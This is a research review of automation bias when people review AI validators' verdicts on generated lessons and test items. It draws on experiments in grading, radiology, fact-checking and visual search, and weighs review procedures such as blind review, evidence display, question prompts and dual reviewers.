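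The teachers deferred to the algorithm, yet when they rated whoever had given the score on qualities such as ability and fairness, they rated the algorithm lower than the colleague in both the harsh and the lenient case. On average, they were also mildly unwilling to let AI grade at all. Goulas and colleagues argue that belief in the algorithm's ability explains most of the extra deference to harsh scores. That is hard to reconcile with the lower ability ratings, and because the teachers gave the ratings after grading, some may have chosen them to fit the grades they had just given. A more cautious reading is that a teacher can distrust AI in general and still leave one of its mistakes uncorrected.

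In a content pipeline, a harsh error is like rejecting a sound item, and a lenient error is like passing a defective one. The main result therefore suggests that a teacher who reviews a sound item after a validator rejects it may be too ready to agree. For approved items, the experiment gives no sign that teachers trust an algorithm's pass more than a colleague's. However, the gaps were larger for lenient scores than for harsh ones under both labels, and teachers let a lot of undeserved credit stand whether it came from an algorithm or a colleague.

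### When disagreeing takes more work

Beck and colleagues tested the effect of effort with 2,784 online participants in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's emissions for 2020, and the participant had to decide whether the value was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

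Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong value as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one. This small extra task led the second group to make fewer corrections, so they accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the first group, and the difference disappeared after statistical adjustment.

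The extra work made people more likely to accept what they were shown, but it didn't make them worse at the task overall. A publisher that requires reviewers to write a reason for each rejection might see the same shift, with reviewers rejecting fewer good items but missing more defective ones. Because few approved items are defective, the additional misses would be hard to see in overall accuracy.

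Offering some participants an extra £0.75, on top of a £1.95 payment, for finishing in the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. A larger or more attainable bonus might have worked better. Participants whose first three values were all wrong did no better on the remaining seven than those whose first three were all right, which is surprising because research on algorithm aversion suggests that early mistakes would make people more wary.

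People's attitudes mattered more. Among participants who had answered a survey about AI and automation a week before the task, those with more negative views caught more of the wrong values and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. This is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants took the survey, but it held after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. It is also consistent with the Greek finding that the extra deference to harsh AI scores was clearest among teachers who were confident with technology, under 51 or educated beyond a bachelor's degree, though some of the differences between those groups of teachers could be due to chance.

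What people caught depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the suggested value | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Value that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, but applying them required some understanding of how companies report emissions. Lack of knowledge also caused false alarms. For one table, the suggested value was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

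This result is a reason to doubt that reviewers will make up for the weaknesses of validators. Validators are also best at catching visible slips, so the two checks may overlap on the errors that least need a second check. Teachers know their curriculum much better than these participants knew emissions accounting, so the gap in how well they catch different kinds of error should be smaller. Because every participant saw an AI suggestion, Beck and colleagues can't tell whether the suggestions lowered the figure to 31% or whether people would have struggled with those tables anyway.

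*The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) tracked mouse movements to study effort in a field experiment on screening innovations. Screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's recommendations to fail a submission overrode them more often. Close attention may lead screeners to disagree, or they may look more closely because they already disagree.

### Experts who knew the AI could be wrong

The people in these experiments were mostly online workers, or teachers spending a few minutes on a survey. Reviewers had a more demanding task in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), which presents an LLM judge for teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, scored 12 videos on ten criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. All scores ran from 1 to 5.

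The experts first scored every video without seeing the judge's opinion. In a second round they saw its score and reasoning for each criterion, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores instead of copying them. Without telling the experts, the researchers had replaced some of the judge's scores with false ones, each at least two points away from the original. They later dropped the cases that nobody could check from the video alone, which left 26 planted errors.

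The experts objected to these false scores 44% of the time, and to 10% of the judge's correct scores. They noticed 55% of the errors of four points, the full length of the scale, and 29% of the errors of two points. They did somewhat better when the false score was too high (51%) than when it was too low (40%). A score that is too high is more like a defective item that passes, but only nine of the 26 false scores were too high.

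If the same rates applied to the 760 approved items in the earlier example, reviewers would object to about 18 of the 40 defective items and 72 of the 720 sound ones, so four out of five objections would be mistaken.

Yet the judge also seemed to help the experts. Where the researchers had not altered its scores, the experts' scores were on average 0.87 points from the reference scores in the first round and 0.73 in the second. This improvement is consistent with the 44%, because it was measured without the planted errors. Advice that is usually right can improve most scores even if people often miss its errors.

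The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. One researcher set the reference scores after reading the judge's comments, which may have moved those scores closer to the judge's. The improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points when measured against references made only from the experts' first-round scores. The study also had no control group that scored the videos twice without AI, so some of the gain may come from the second look.

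Agreement among the experts also rose, which Dong and colleagues treat as separate evidence that the judge helped. This evidence is weak because twelve people who read the same advice will tend to agree more even if the advice is bad. Beck and colleagues warn about this problem in studies where people correct a machine's labels.

Experts rarely adopted the judge's errors. They changed their own score in 21% of the cases with a planted error, and only 17% of those changes moved toward the false score, or about 11 of 312 ratings. But they had already scored the work before they saw the judge's score, whereas a reviewer who opens an item marked "passed" has not yet formed an opinion.

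In one video, by contrast, the judge flagged an error that all 12 experts had accepted in the first round. The video explained meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and placed the copying of DNA in a stage called prophase I. The copying actually happens before the division begins. One expert commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge the explanation. Automation bias can't explain why the experts missed the error, because they hadn't yet seen the judge's assessment. Dong and colleagues count up to 16 cases in which the judge may have caught something the experts had missed.

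Hiding a validator's findings from reviewers would therefore have a drawback too, at least when the reviewers don't know the subject. There may also be faults that no reader can see. In *Looks good on paper*, 109 university lecturers thought generated exam questions were broadly similar in quality to human-written ones, but the generated exams measured students' knowledge less well.

### Reviewers who overrule a validator that is right

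Reviewers show automation bias, but they also reject good AI advice. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the tutors rejected good advice more often than the other participants did. Chen and colleagues interpret this as experts trusting AI too little.

Calling the tutors "experts" may be generous, since their average age was 22 and they did no better than the other participants when neither group had help. The same independence also helped them when GPT-4 was wrong. For a publisher that wants to find the validator's mistakes, the tutors would be the better choice, even though their overall accuracy was lower.

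In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI* (Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues, 2026), four educators in Brazil classified medical exam questions by the kind of thinking they require, from remembering a fact to creating something new. They could consult a version of ChatGPT that had matched an expert's classification on 95 of 100 other questions. They followed its suggestion about 75% of the time. When they didn't, they were typically right only 29% of the time, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

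With only four educators and 30 questions each, the exact figure means little. More importantly, one should expect a low figure whenever the AI is more accurate than the person. Suppose an AI judges 95% of items correctly and a reviewer 70%, they make their mistakes independently, and each item is either sound or defective. In 1,000 items, the reviewer will be right and the AI wrong on 35, and the reverse will be true on 285. The reviewer is then right in only 11% of the disagreements, even without being overconfident.

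Those disagreements can still be worthwhile, because a reviewer who never overrules the validator can't catch any of the defects it missed. If replacing an item takes ten minutes and a defect that gets past review wastes 100, one correct rejection saves 90 minutes, which offsets nine mistaken ones.

### What this means for approved items

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of this question, in which educators review generated items with and without a "passed" label. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews 14 studies of automated checks on test questions, none of which makes this comparison. It recommends comparing unaided review with review that includes flags, explanations or suggested revisions, and counting the defects each removes and introduces.

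The closest of the 14 is Menze, Radović and Seidel (2026), in which 19 teachers wrote multiple-choice questions with and without AI support. The questions made with AI had more flaws, and the teachers interacted less with them. The study's title attributes this to automation bias. Moore and Diana are not convinced, because the tasks came in a fixed order, teachers chose whether to edit, and the automated labels used to count flaws were imperfect. The AI may also have written worse questions initially. The teachers were also writing questions with an AI rather than checking questions that a validator had passed.

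The studies of grading and other judgments show that an AI's verdict can change what people decide, whether they are trained tutors or people with no experience. This can happen even when the evidence is easy to check, as it was for the Greek teachers. Reviewers of lessons and test questions are probably susceptible too.

These experiments are a poor guide to the size of the effect. A teacher who raises a score from 5, which was too harsh, to 7 has corrected most of the mistake, but a reviewer has to accept or reject a whole item, so one who is only half persuaded that something is wrong may let the error through. The Greek teachers also had a list of right and wrong answers in front of them, while a reviewer has to look for a fault without knowing whether there is one. On the other hand, a teacher about to use an item with a real class has more reason to read it carefully than someone filling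 in a survey. Errors were far more common in these experiments than they should be among approved items, and people may search differently when errors are rare.

The results from Chen and colleagues suggest the rough size of the effect, though they come mostly from wrong rejections. The verdict cut the share of GPT-4's mistakes that people caught by about 30% for the tutors and 47% for the other participants. If a reviewer's catch rate of 60% fell in the same proportions, it would drop to about 42% or 32%. In the example with 760 approved items, the reviewer would then catch about 17 or 13 of the 40 defects instead of 24, and the break-even loss for full review would rise from 63 minutes to about 90 or 120.

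## Does a more accurate validator make human review less effective?

The reviewer in the running example reads 760 approved items, 40 of them defective, or one in 19. Suppose the publisher switches to a validator that catches 90% of defective drafts instead of 80% and still wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. The reviewer then reads 740 items, 20 of them defective, or one in 37. If the validator caught 95% of defective drafts, one item in 73 would be defective.

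Reviewers might catch a smaller share of defects in items screened by a more accurate validator, for any of three reasons. After accepting thirty sound items in a row, they may stop expecting a defect. They may also trust the validator more once they learn that it is usually right. And the defects that a better validator misses are probably harder to see. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

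### Rare defects

The best-known evidence on how rarity affects detection comes from people searching pictures, so applying it to lessons and test questions is an extrapolation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in images somewhat like x-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep correctly answering "no target" give up each search sooner.

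Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. They warned everyone that tools would usually be rare and told them to resist answering "no" automatically. Ten participants missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays had one and 31% when 2% did. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of the displays had a tool, this group missed 27% of the tools before corrections and 10% after. In many cases, people had apparently seen the tool but had already pressed the wrong key.

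That is encouraging for content review. People in this experiment took less than three seconds per display, while a reviewer may spend a minute or two on an item and can usually go back to it.

But rarity also seems to affect experts who take their time. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that cancer still appeared in only about 1% of the images. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours. The miss rate was 30% in the clinic and 12% in the sitting. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the sitting, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

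Besides rarity, the two settings differed in that the sitting was obviously an experiment and no patient depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made people less careful in the sitting, which would have hidden some of the effect of rarity. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

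Part of the effect is a change in how much doubt a person needs before raising an alarm. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. They caught 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. The radiologists who had read the same images during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, caught 61% and cleared 98%. A content reviewer who rarely sees a defect may likewise let small doubts pass, which is partly sensible because most of those doubts are about sound items.

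Routing can make defects rarer or more common for a reviewer. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranked machine translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by risk. A panel of language models found major errors in 28% of the 500 riskiest translations and 1.8% of a sample from the lowest-risk group. At those rates, a reviewer would meet a major error about every four items in the first group and about every 56 in the second. The models' labels may be wrong, but the gap is large. In the running example, the 160 doubtful items have a defect rate of almost 19%, so a reviewer who reads only those has less reason to stop expecting defects.

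When defects are rare, it is hard to get people to search for them as they would for common ones. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, but the bursts also increased false alarms.

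### A good record

Trust, unlike rarity, depends on what people believe about the machine. The classic test is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They kept a moving target centered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch any fault the software missed.

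*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri et al., 1992) describes an experiment of this design with 24 people. Sixteen faults appeared on four gauges in each ten-minute period, and each fault lasted ten seconds unless someone corrected it. The software always caught 14 of the 16 faults for some people and always caught nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine from one period to the next. The people with alternating software soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those with constant software did much worse.

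When the software's performance stayed constant, people's vigilance did not differ significantly between the version that caught 14 of 16 faults every ten minutes and the one that caught nine. The better version left two faults for the person to find in that time, and the worse one left seven. So neither a better record nor having fewer faults to find clearly reduced vigilance, although the groups were small enough to hide a moderate effect. Vigilance did depend on whether the software's performance stayed constant or varied. Both constant versions were far less reliable than a good validator's approvals, and people may respond differently to a machine that almost never fails.

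In the 1993 paper, people who only had to watch the gauges were very efficient at catching the faults the software missed, and changes in the software's reliability had no effect. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers had told people to focus on the other two tasks, which probably encouraged them to neglect the gauges. If the result carries over to reviewing educational content, trust in the validator should be a bigger problem for a teacher who checks a worksheet while planning the rest of the day than for a full-time reviewer.

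Newer experiments don't clearly show that people check a more accurate AI less carefully. Beck and colleagues, for example, found that the accuracy of the first three AI values made no difference to how well people checked the rest. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares how AI help affected people's accuracy on 46 items where the model was right and 76 where it was wrong. When the model was right, help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance, so the help didn't measurably harm them. The items in both groups had low confidence scores, though, and the model was wrong on 62% of them. A validator's approval in the running example is wrong only about 5% of the time, which gives a reviewer far less reason for suspicion.

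The mammogram study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues better shows how an AI's opinion can affect experts. The three radiologists reread the same images after six weeks, this time with an AI's scores and marks. They caught 75% of the cancers, down from 81%, and cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%. They found 16 cancers that they had missed before, but missed 39 that they had found. The researchers had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, so it flagged far fewer women than the radiologists had, and the radiologists' decisions moved closer to the AI's. They deferred to it more often on subtle signs, such as slightly distorted tissue, than on clear ones.

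Their reading time also fell, from an average of 21 seconds to 13. Because the AI readings always came second, practice may explain some of the drop.

### Hard defects

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of defects after the validator improves, even if they are fully alert and distrust it. Suppose that 30 of the 40 defects in the running example are easy and 10 are hard, and that the reviewer catches 80% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. The reviewer then catches 24 of 40, or 60%. If a better validator removes 20 more of the easy defects, the reviewer catches 8 of the remaining 20, or 40%. If further improvement removes the last 10 easy defects, the reviewer catches none of the 10 that remain.

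The reviewer has not changed, and escapes have fallen from 16 to 12 to 10. As long as a better validator still catches everything the old one did, escapes can rise only if the reviewer starts missing defects they would have caught before. The catch rate, however, can fall just because the remaining defects are harder, so a publisher that sees it fall can't assume its reviewers have become careless.

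The tutors' unaided mistakes in the study by Chen and colleagues suggest that people and models find some of the same cases hard. For these cases, reviewers need a source to check against, more time, or a colleague who knows the subject better. Reminding them to concentrate won't help much.

### How far can the reviewer's catch rate fall?

If a reviewer reads every approved item, the earlier formula for escapes gives (1 − *s*)(1 − *h*) as the share of all defects that get past both checks, where *s* is the validator's catch rate and *h* is the reviewer's catch rate on defects the validator missed.

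When *s* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.6, 8% of defects escape. The table shows how low the reviewer's catch rate can go before a better validator leaves learners worse off than that:

| Validator's catch rate | Defects it misses | Reviewer's catch rate at which 8% escape |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 60% |
| 85% | 15% | about 47% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% |
| 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 95% | 5% | Fewer than 8% escape even with no reviewer |

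A fall in the reviewer's catch rate from 60% to below 20% would be much larger than the one Wolfe and colleagues measured. In their experiment, the catch rate fell by about a quarter, from 93% to 70%, when targets went from one image in two to one in a hundred. The same proportional fall would lower a 60% catch rate to 45%, and with a validator that catches 90% of defects, only 5.5% of all defects would escape both checks.

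That calculation may be too optimistic, because a catch rate that starts at 60% can fall differently from one that starts at 93%. If the *odds* of catching a defect (the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it) fell by the same factor as in the experiment, 60% would become about 21%, and the better validator would bring almost no improvement. But the drop from one defect in 19 items to one in 37 is much smaller than the drop Wolfe and colleagues tested. Rarity alone probably won't cancel the benefit, although rarity and trust together might come close.

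Full review may no longer be worth the reviewer's time, however, even though fewer defects escape. With a 95% validator, the reviewer spends 1,460 minutes reading 730 items that contain 10 defects. Even if the reviewer still catches 60% of them, each defect caught takes about 243 minutes, compared with 63 in the original example. If the catch rate falls to 20%, each takes 730 minutes.

### The same calculation by kind of defect

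The validator's overall catch rate can rise even if it still misses most defects of one kind. Suppose that 160 of the 200 defective drafts have wrong answers and 40 are at the wrong level for the class. The old validator catches 80% of the wrong answers but only 20% of the wrong-level drafts, or 136 defects in all. The new one catches 95% of the wrong answers but still only 20% of the wrong-level drafts, so its overall catch rate is 80%, up from 68%.

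| Escapes | Old validator, reviewer catches 60% | New validator, reviewer catches 60% | New validator, reviewer catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | about 13 | about 3 | about 5 |
| Wrong level | about 13 | about 13 | about 19 |
| Total | about 26 | 16 | 24 |

In the last column, the reviewer has relaxed because the answers are nearly always right. The total is still slightly lower than with the old validator, but about 50% more items reach students at the wrong level, because the validator got no better at catching them and the reviewer got worse. If the reviewer stops thinking about level altogether, all 32 wrong-level items that the validator missed will get through. A publisher might accept more of these items in exchange for fewer wrong answers, but it should make that choice knowingly.

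These rates are invented, but validators do seem to be this uneven. In VeriMath, teachers flagged only two wrong answers, but the average scores for level fell below the pass mark. In another field, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on 145 verified errors in research manuscripts. The models most often caught invalid statistical claims and related errors, and Pixtral-Large caught about two-thirds of these. Across all kinds of error, the two models caught 12%, or 22% when the prompt told them to verify the work.

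The effect of a more accurate validator on human review depends greatly on whether reviewers relax about everything or only about the faults that have become rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff attributes this to people adjusting their search to how often each kind appears, though players may also have been less familiar with the rarest ones.

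If reviewers adjust as the players did, a better check on answers would make them less alert to wrong answers but not to material at the wrong level, which would be a reasonable use of their time. But the players saw how often each target turned up. A reviewer who sees only "passed" doesn't know which faults the validator looked for, and may become less alert to all of them. In either case, reviewers could miss a very rare but harmful fault, such as an offensive reading passage.

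### The Swedish mammography trial

A Swedish trial shows that machine scoring can reduce human reading of mammograms without reducing cancer detection. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

Two radiologists read every examination in the group screened without AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score. Examinations at low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist and those at high risk went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also helped the radiologists decide. An interim analysis found 44% less screen reading, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*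 (2026), so most examinations in the AI group must have had only one reader.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last row counts cancers that screening missed or that appeared soon afterwards. The difference could be due to chance, and the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's main aim of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher.

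Cancer is rare in screening, and the radiologists knew that software had already scored the images. Rarity and trust in the software could both have made their review less effective, but either these effects were small or the benefits of the AI outweighed them. The trial can't separate these explanations because it tested the scores, the allocation of readers and the help with detection together. Sending high-risk examinations to two readers may itself have helped, since cancer was more common in that group and the readers had more reason to look for it.

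A publisher should be careful about taking this as support for less review. At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial, and the savings came from dropping the second reader for most of them. Many publishers have only one reviewer, and the trial did not test removing the only reader.

The software also looked for the same disease as the radiologists, and two years of follow-up showed which cancers both had missed. A content validator may rate an item as low risk because its answer is right, even though the item is far too hard for the class, and no registry will later record that students couldn't do it. To follow the Swedish design, a publisher would need either a risk score that covers every important kind of defect or a reviewer who checks every item for the kinds the score leaves out.

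## Which review procedures reduce automation bias?

A publisher can change what its reviewers see, the order in which they see it, and what they must do before accepting an item. Researchers have tested few of these procedures on teaching material. Most of the evidence comes from fact-checking, radiology and data extraction, so applying it to lessons and test questions is an extrapolation.

The running example gives a rough limit on how long a procedure should take per item. If the word "passed" lowers a reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 42% or 32%, as results from Chen and colleagues suggest it might, between 7 and 11 more of the 40 defects escape. Each escape loses 100 minutes, so a procedure that removed the whole effect would save 700 to 1,100 minutes over 760 items, or about 55 to 87 seconds per item. A procedure that takes longer than that needs some other benefit to justify the time.

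### Judging before seeing the verdict

In *blind review*, the reviewer reads the item and records a decision without seeing the validator's verdict, which the publisher can reveal afterwards or keep hidden. Reviewers can't anchor on a verdict they haven't seen, and they have to look for faults themselves instead of looking for reasons to agree.

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and pauses that require a doctor to consider a second diagnosis before settling on the first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) applied it to AI advice and found that forcing functions reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, though people found the most effective designs frustrating.

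Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, concludes from earlier research that forcing works more reliably than explanations when people make one-off decisions. But it cites a 373-participant experiment on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites a study that had people read first, highlight text or form their own view, as evidence that forcing can make automation bias worse.

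A forced step doesn't guarantee attention, since a tired reviewer can click "accept" just as quickly when the verdict is hidden. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, having to correct rejected values made people accept more wrong ones, so it seems better to make accepting take more work. For example, a reviewer could be required to solve the fractions question and type in 6 before seeing the answer key. The reviewer would then spot a wrong key of 3/32 at once, but solving harder problems would take far longer than 87 seconds.

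Hiding the verdict takes almost no effort, but reviewers can still infer it if they know that their queue contains only approved items. To make the review properly blind, the publisher would have to mix in some rejected items. In the running example, adding 60 of the 240 rejects would take two more hours of reading. About 40 of the 60 would be defective, so reviewers would see a defect in one item in 10 instead of one in 19, which might also keep them more alert. Nobody appears to have tried this with generated lessons.

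### Human first, model second

A publisher can also have people review the drafts before any model judges them. In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026), people found and recorded all 2,507 comparisons between AI and other scientific methods from published papers. GPT-4 then located the supporting evidence, checked the numbers against the paper and marked any disagreement for a person to settle.

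Manso and colleagues used a "manual-first, LLM-second" order to avoid automation bias. They describe this procedure but do not report testing whether the order reduced errors.

Whether the reviewer or the validator goes first doesn't by itself change how many defective drafts get through. If a reviewer catches 60% of the 200 defective drafts, 80 remain, and a validator that catches 80% of those leaves 16, the same as when the validator goes first. Human-first review helps only if the validator's verdict would have influenced the reviewer. If seeing "passed" would have lowered the reviewer's catch rate to 42%, human-first review stops about seven more defective drafts. But the reviewer has to read all 1,000 drafts instead of 760, which takes eight more hours, or about 70 minutes for each additional defective draft stopped.

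Blind review of the approved items should bring most of the same benefit at lower cost. A publisher that still prefers human review to come first can run the format and arithmetic checks before it and only the LLM judge after it. The judge should not see the human reviewer's verdict either, because Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded but Not Immune* that models can also be influenced by a claim that someone has already checked the work.

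### Evidence in place of a verdict

The review tool can show reviewers the material they need to judge an item, such as the passage that should support an answer, instead of an automated verdict. This saves them search time without telling them what to conclude.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the most detailed test. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a rating. The researchers showed different parts of this output to separate groups. They were most interested in 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

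People without help were right on 69.3% of those sentences, and people who saw only the search results and quotations were right on 73.3%. The quotations helped when the fact-checker's hidden rating was correct and did no harm when it was wrong. The separate figures for the unaided group imply an overall accuracy nearer 67%, so the size of the gain is a little uncertain.

When people also saw the reasoning and ratings, they were right 84% to 86% of the time if the fact-checker was right. If it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and there was no clear gain overall. A rating alone, the closest match to the word "passed", did no statistically clear harm, but people relied on it too much when it came with reasoning or a confidence score. Chen and colleagues similarly found that written reasoning made people follow GPT-4 more often, whether it was right or wrong.

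The benefit of the quotations didn't last. When the researchers later tested the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences. The full output with ratings and confidence now made people less accurate. An experienced editor might therefore gain little from seeing evidence, but still do better without seeing the model's conclusion.

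Evidence also has to be quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. A two-sentence quotation beside a factual question meets that condition, and so does a list of the spelling patterns a class has learned, placed beside a decodable passage, but a page of algebra may not. The publisher has to build a tool that finds the right source and quotes it exactly. Even then, a model that selects only supporting passages could mislead the reviewer.

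### Questions about what the validator can't see

A reviewer who only has to accept or reject an item may spend most of the time rechecking the arithmetic. The publisher can instead ask the reviewer about faults that the validator is bad at catching. For the fractions question, it might ask which earlier lesson taught the method in the solution, and whether an eleven-year-old could read any word in two ways. Passing an arithmetic check doesn't answer either question, so the reviewer has less to defer to.

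No study here tests such questions on approved items, but a radiology experiment offers indirect support. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had used only the X-ray. Seeing the history, which included lab results and the reason for the scan, brought the radiologists' assessments about 4% closer to those of a panel of specialists. The AI's predictions made no significant difference on average. So information that the AI lacks can help reviewers, though the experiment doesn't show that asking them questions makes them use it.

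*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar but untested proposal for people who check a model's judgments of search results. They would break a complex judgment into smaller steps and give their reasoning at each one. Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, suggested that developers could train AI tools to concentrate on information that people aren't already using (interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy).

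Three questions at 20 seconds each would add a minute per item, which is within the limit calculated earlier only if the effect of the verdict is fairly large. Reviewers may also stop looking for problems that aren't on the list. An open question about what else might be wrong would help a little, and it is harder to write an answer than to tick a box without reading the item.

### Two independent reviewers

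If two reviewers each catch 60% of the 40 defects and make their mistakes independently, about six defects escape, compared with 16 for a single reviewer. The second reviewer should not see the first one's decision, because it could also anchor their judgment.

In practice, both reviewers are likely to miss the same hard defects. If each catches 80% of the 30 easy defects and none of the 10 hard ones, as in the earlier example, the second reviewer finds about five of the six easy defects that the first one missed. That takes another 25 hours of reading, or more than five hours per additional defect found. If either reviewer can reject an item, there will also be more false rejections. If both must agree, someone has to settle the disputes.

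Jain and colleagues measured the benefit of combining independent judgments. One person working without help judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and the majority of a group judged 80.6% correctly. But the groups averaged five or six people, which few publishers could afford.

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu et al., 2026) describes a payment scheme meant to make reviewers more careful. Its benchmark, KINA, contains 899 difficult questions from 261 fields for testing language models. Two experts reviewed each question separately against six criteria. Both received a basic wage, and the one with the higher-scoring review received a bonus if the score was high enough. To stop reviewers from approving everything without reading it, the organizers also audited a random 5% to 10% of approved questions and penalized both reviewers financially if they found a flaw.

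The paper proves that, under its assumptions, every reviewer is better off working carefully if the bonus is larger than the cost of the extra effort divided by the smallest increase in the chance of winning from doing so. For example, if careful reading takes extra effort worth $6 to a reviewer and raises the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points, the bonus must exceed $20. The proof doesn't show that real reviewers respond this way, or that they won't collude over time.

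Jin and colleagues also compared their records from before and after the change:

| | Flat payment | Bonus, audits and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Items that reviewers sent back or rejected | 41% | 58% |
| Flaws that one reviewer found and the other missed | 49% | 32% |
| Items approved by both that failed an audit | 8.7% | 3.4% |

These figures are encouraging, but they compare two periods rather than randomized groups. The reviewers may have gained experience, or the organizers may have recruited better ones. The first row could also rise because the drafts got worse or reviewers rejected more sound items, so it isn't a catch rate. It is unclear where the 8.7% comes from, because the paper describes the first period as having no audits. The bonus, audits and penalty were also introduced together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Beck and colleagues randomized a small bonus and found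 no clear effect.

The penalty is likely to work less well on approved items, where defects are much rarer. Suppose a reviewer who cares only about pay can save two minutes by accepting an item unread. In the running example, there is about a 3.2% chance that the item has a defect the reviewer would have caught, and a 5% chance that the item is audited. The penalty would have to equal at least 21 hours' pay to outweigh the time saved. If half of the items had a defect that a careful reviewer would catch, 80 minutes' pay would be enough. Adding items with known errors to the queue would make careless approval riskier without such a harsh penalty.

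### Dividing the items between people and machines

Under this arrangement, the validator decides some items by itself and people decide the rest. Unlike in ordinary routing, the reviewers never see the validator's verdict, score or reasons, so they have no advice to follow too closely or ignore.

The radiology experiment is the strongest evidence for this. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions moved their assessments toward it but didn't make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI's predictions were confident that a disease was absent, but fell when the predictions were uncertain. The radiologists also took about 4% longer with the predictions.

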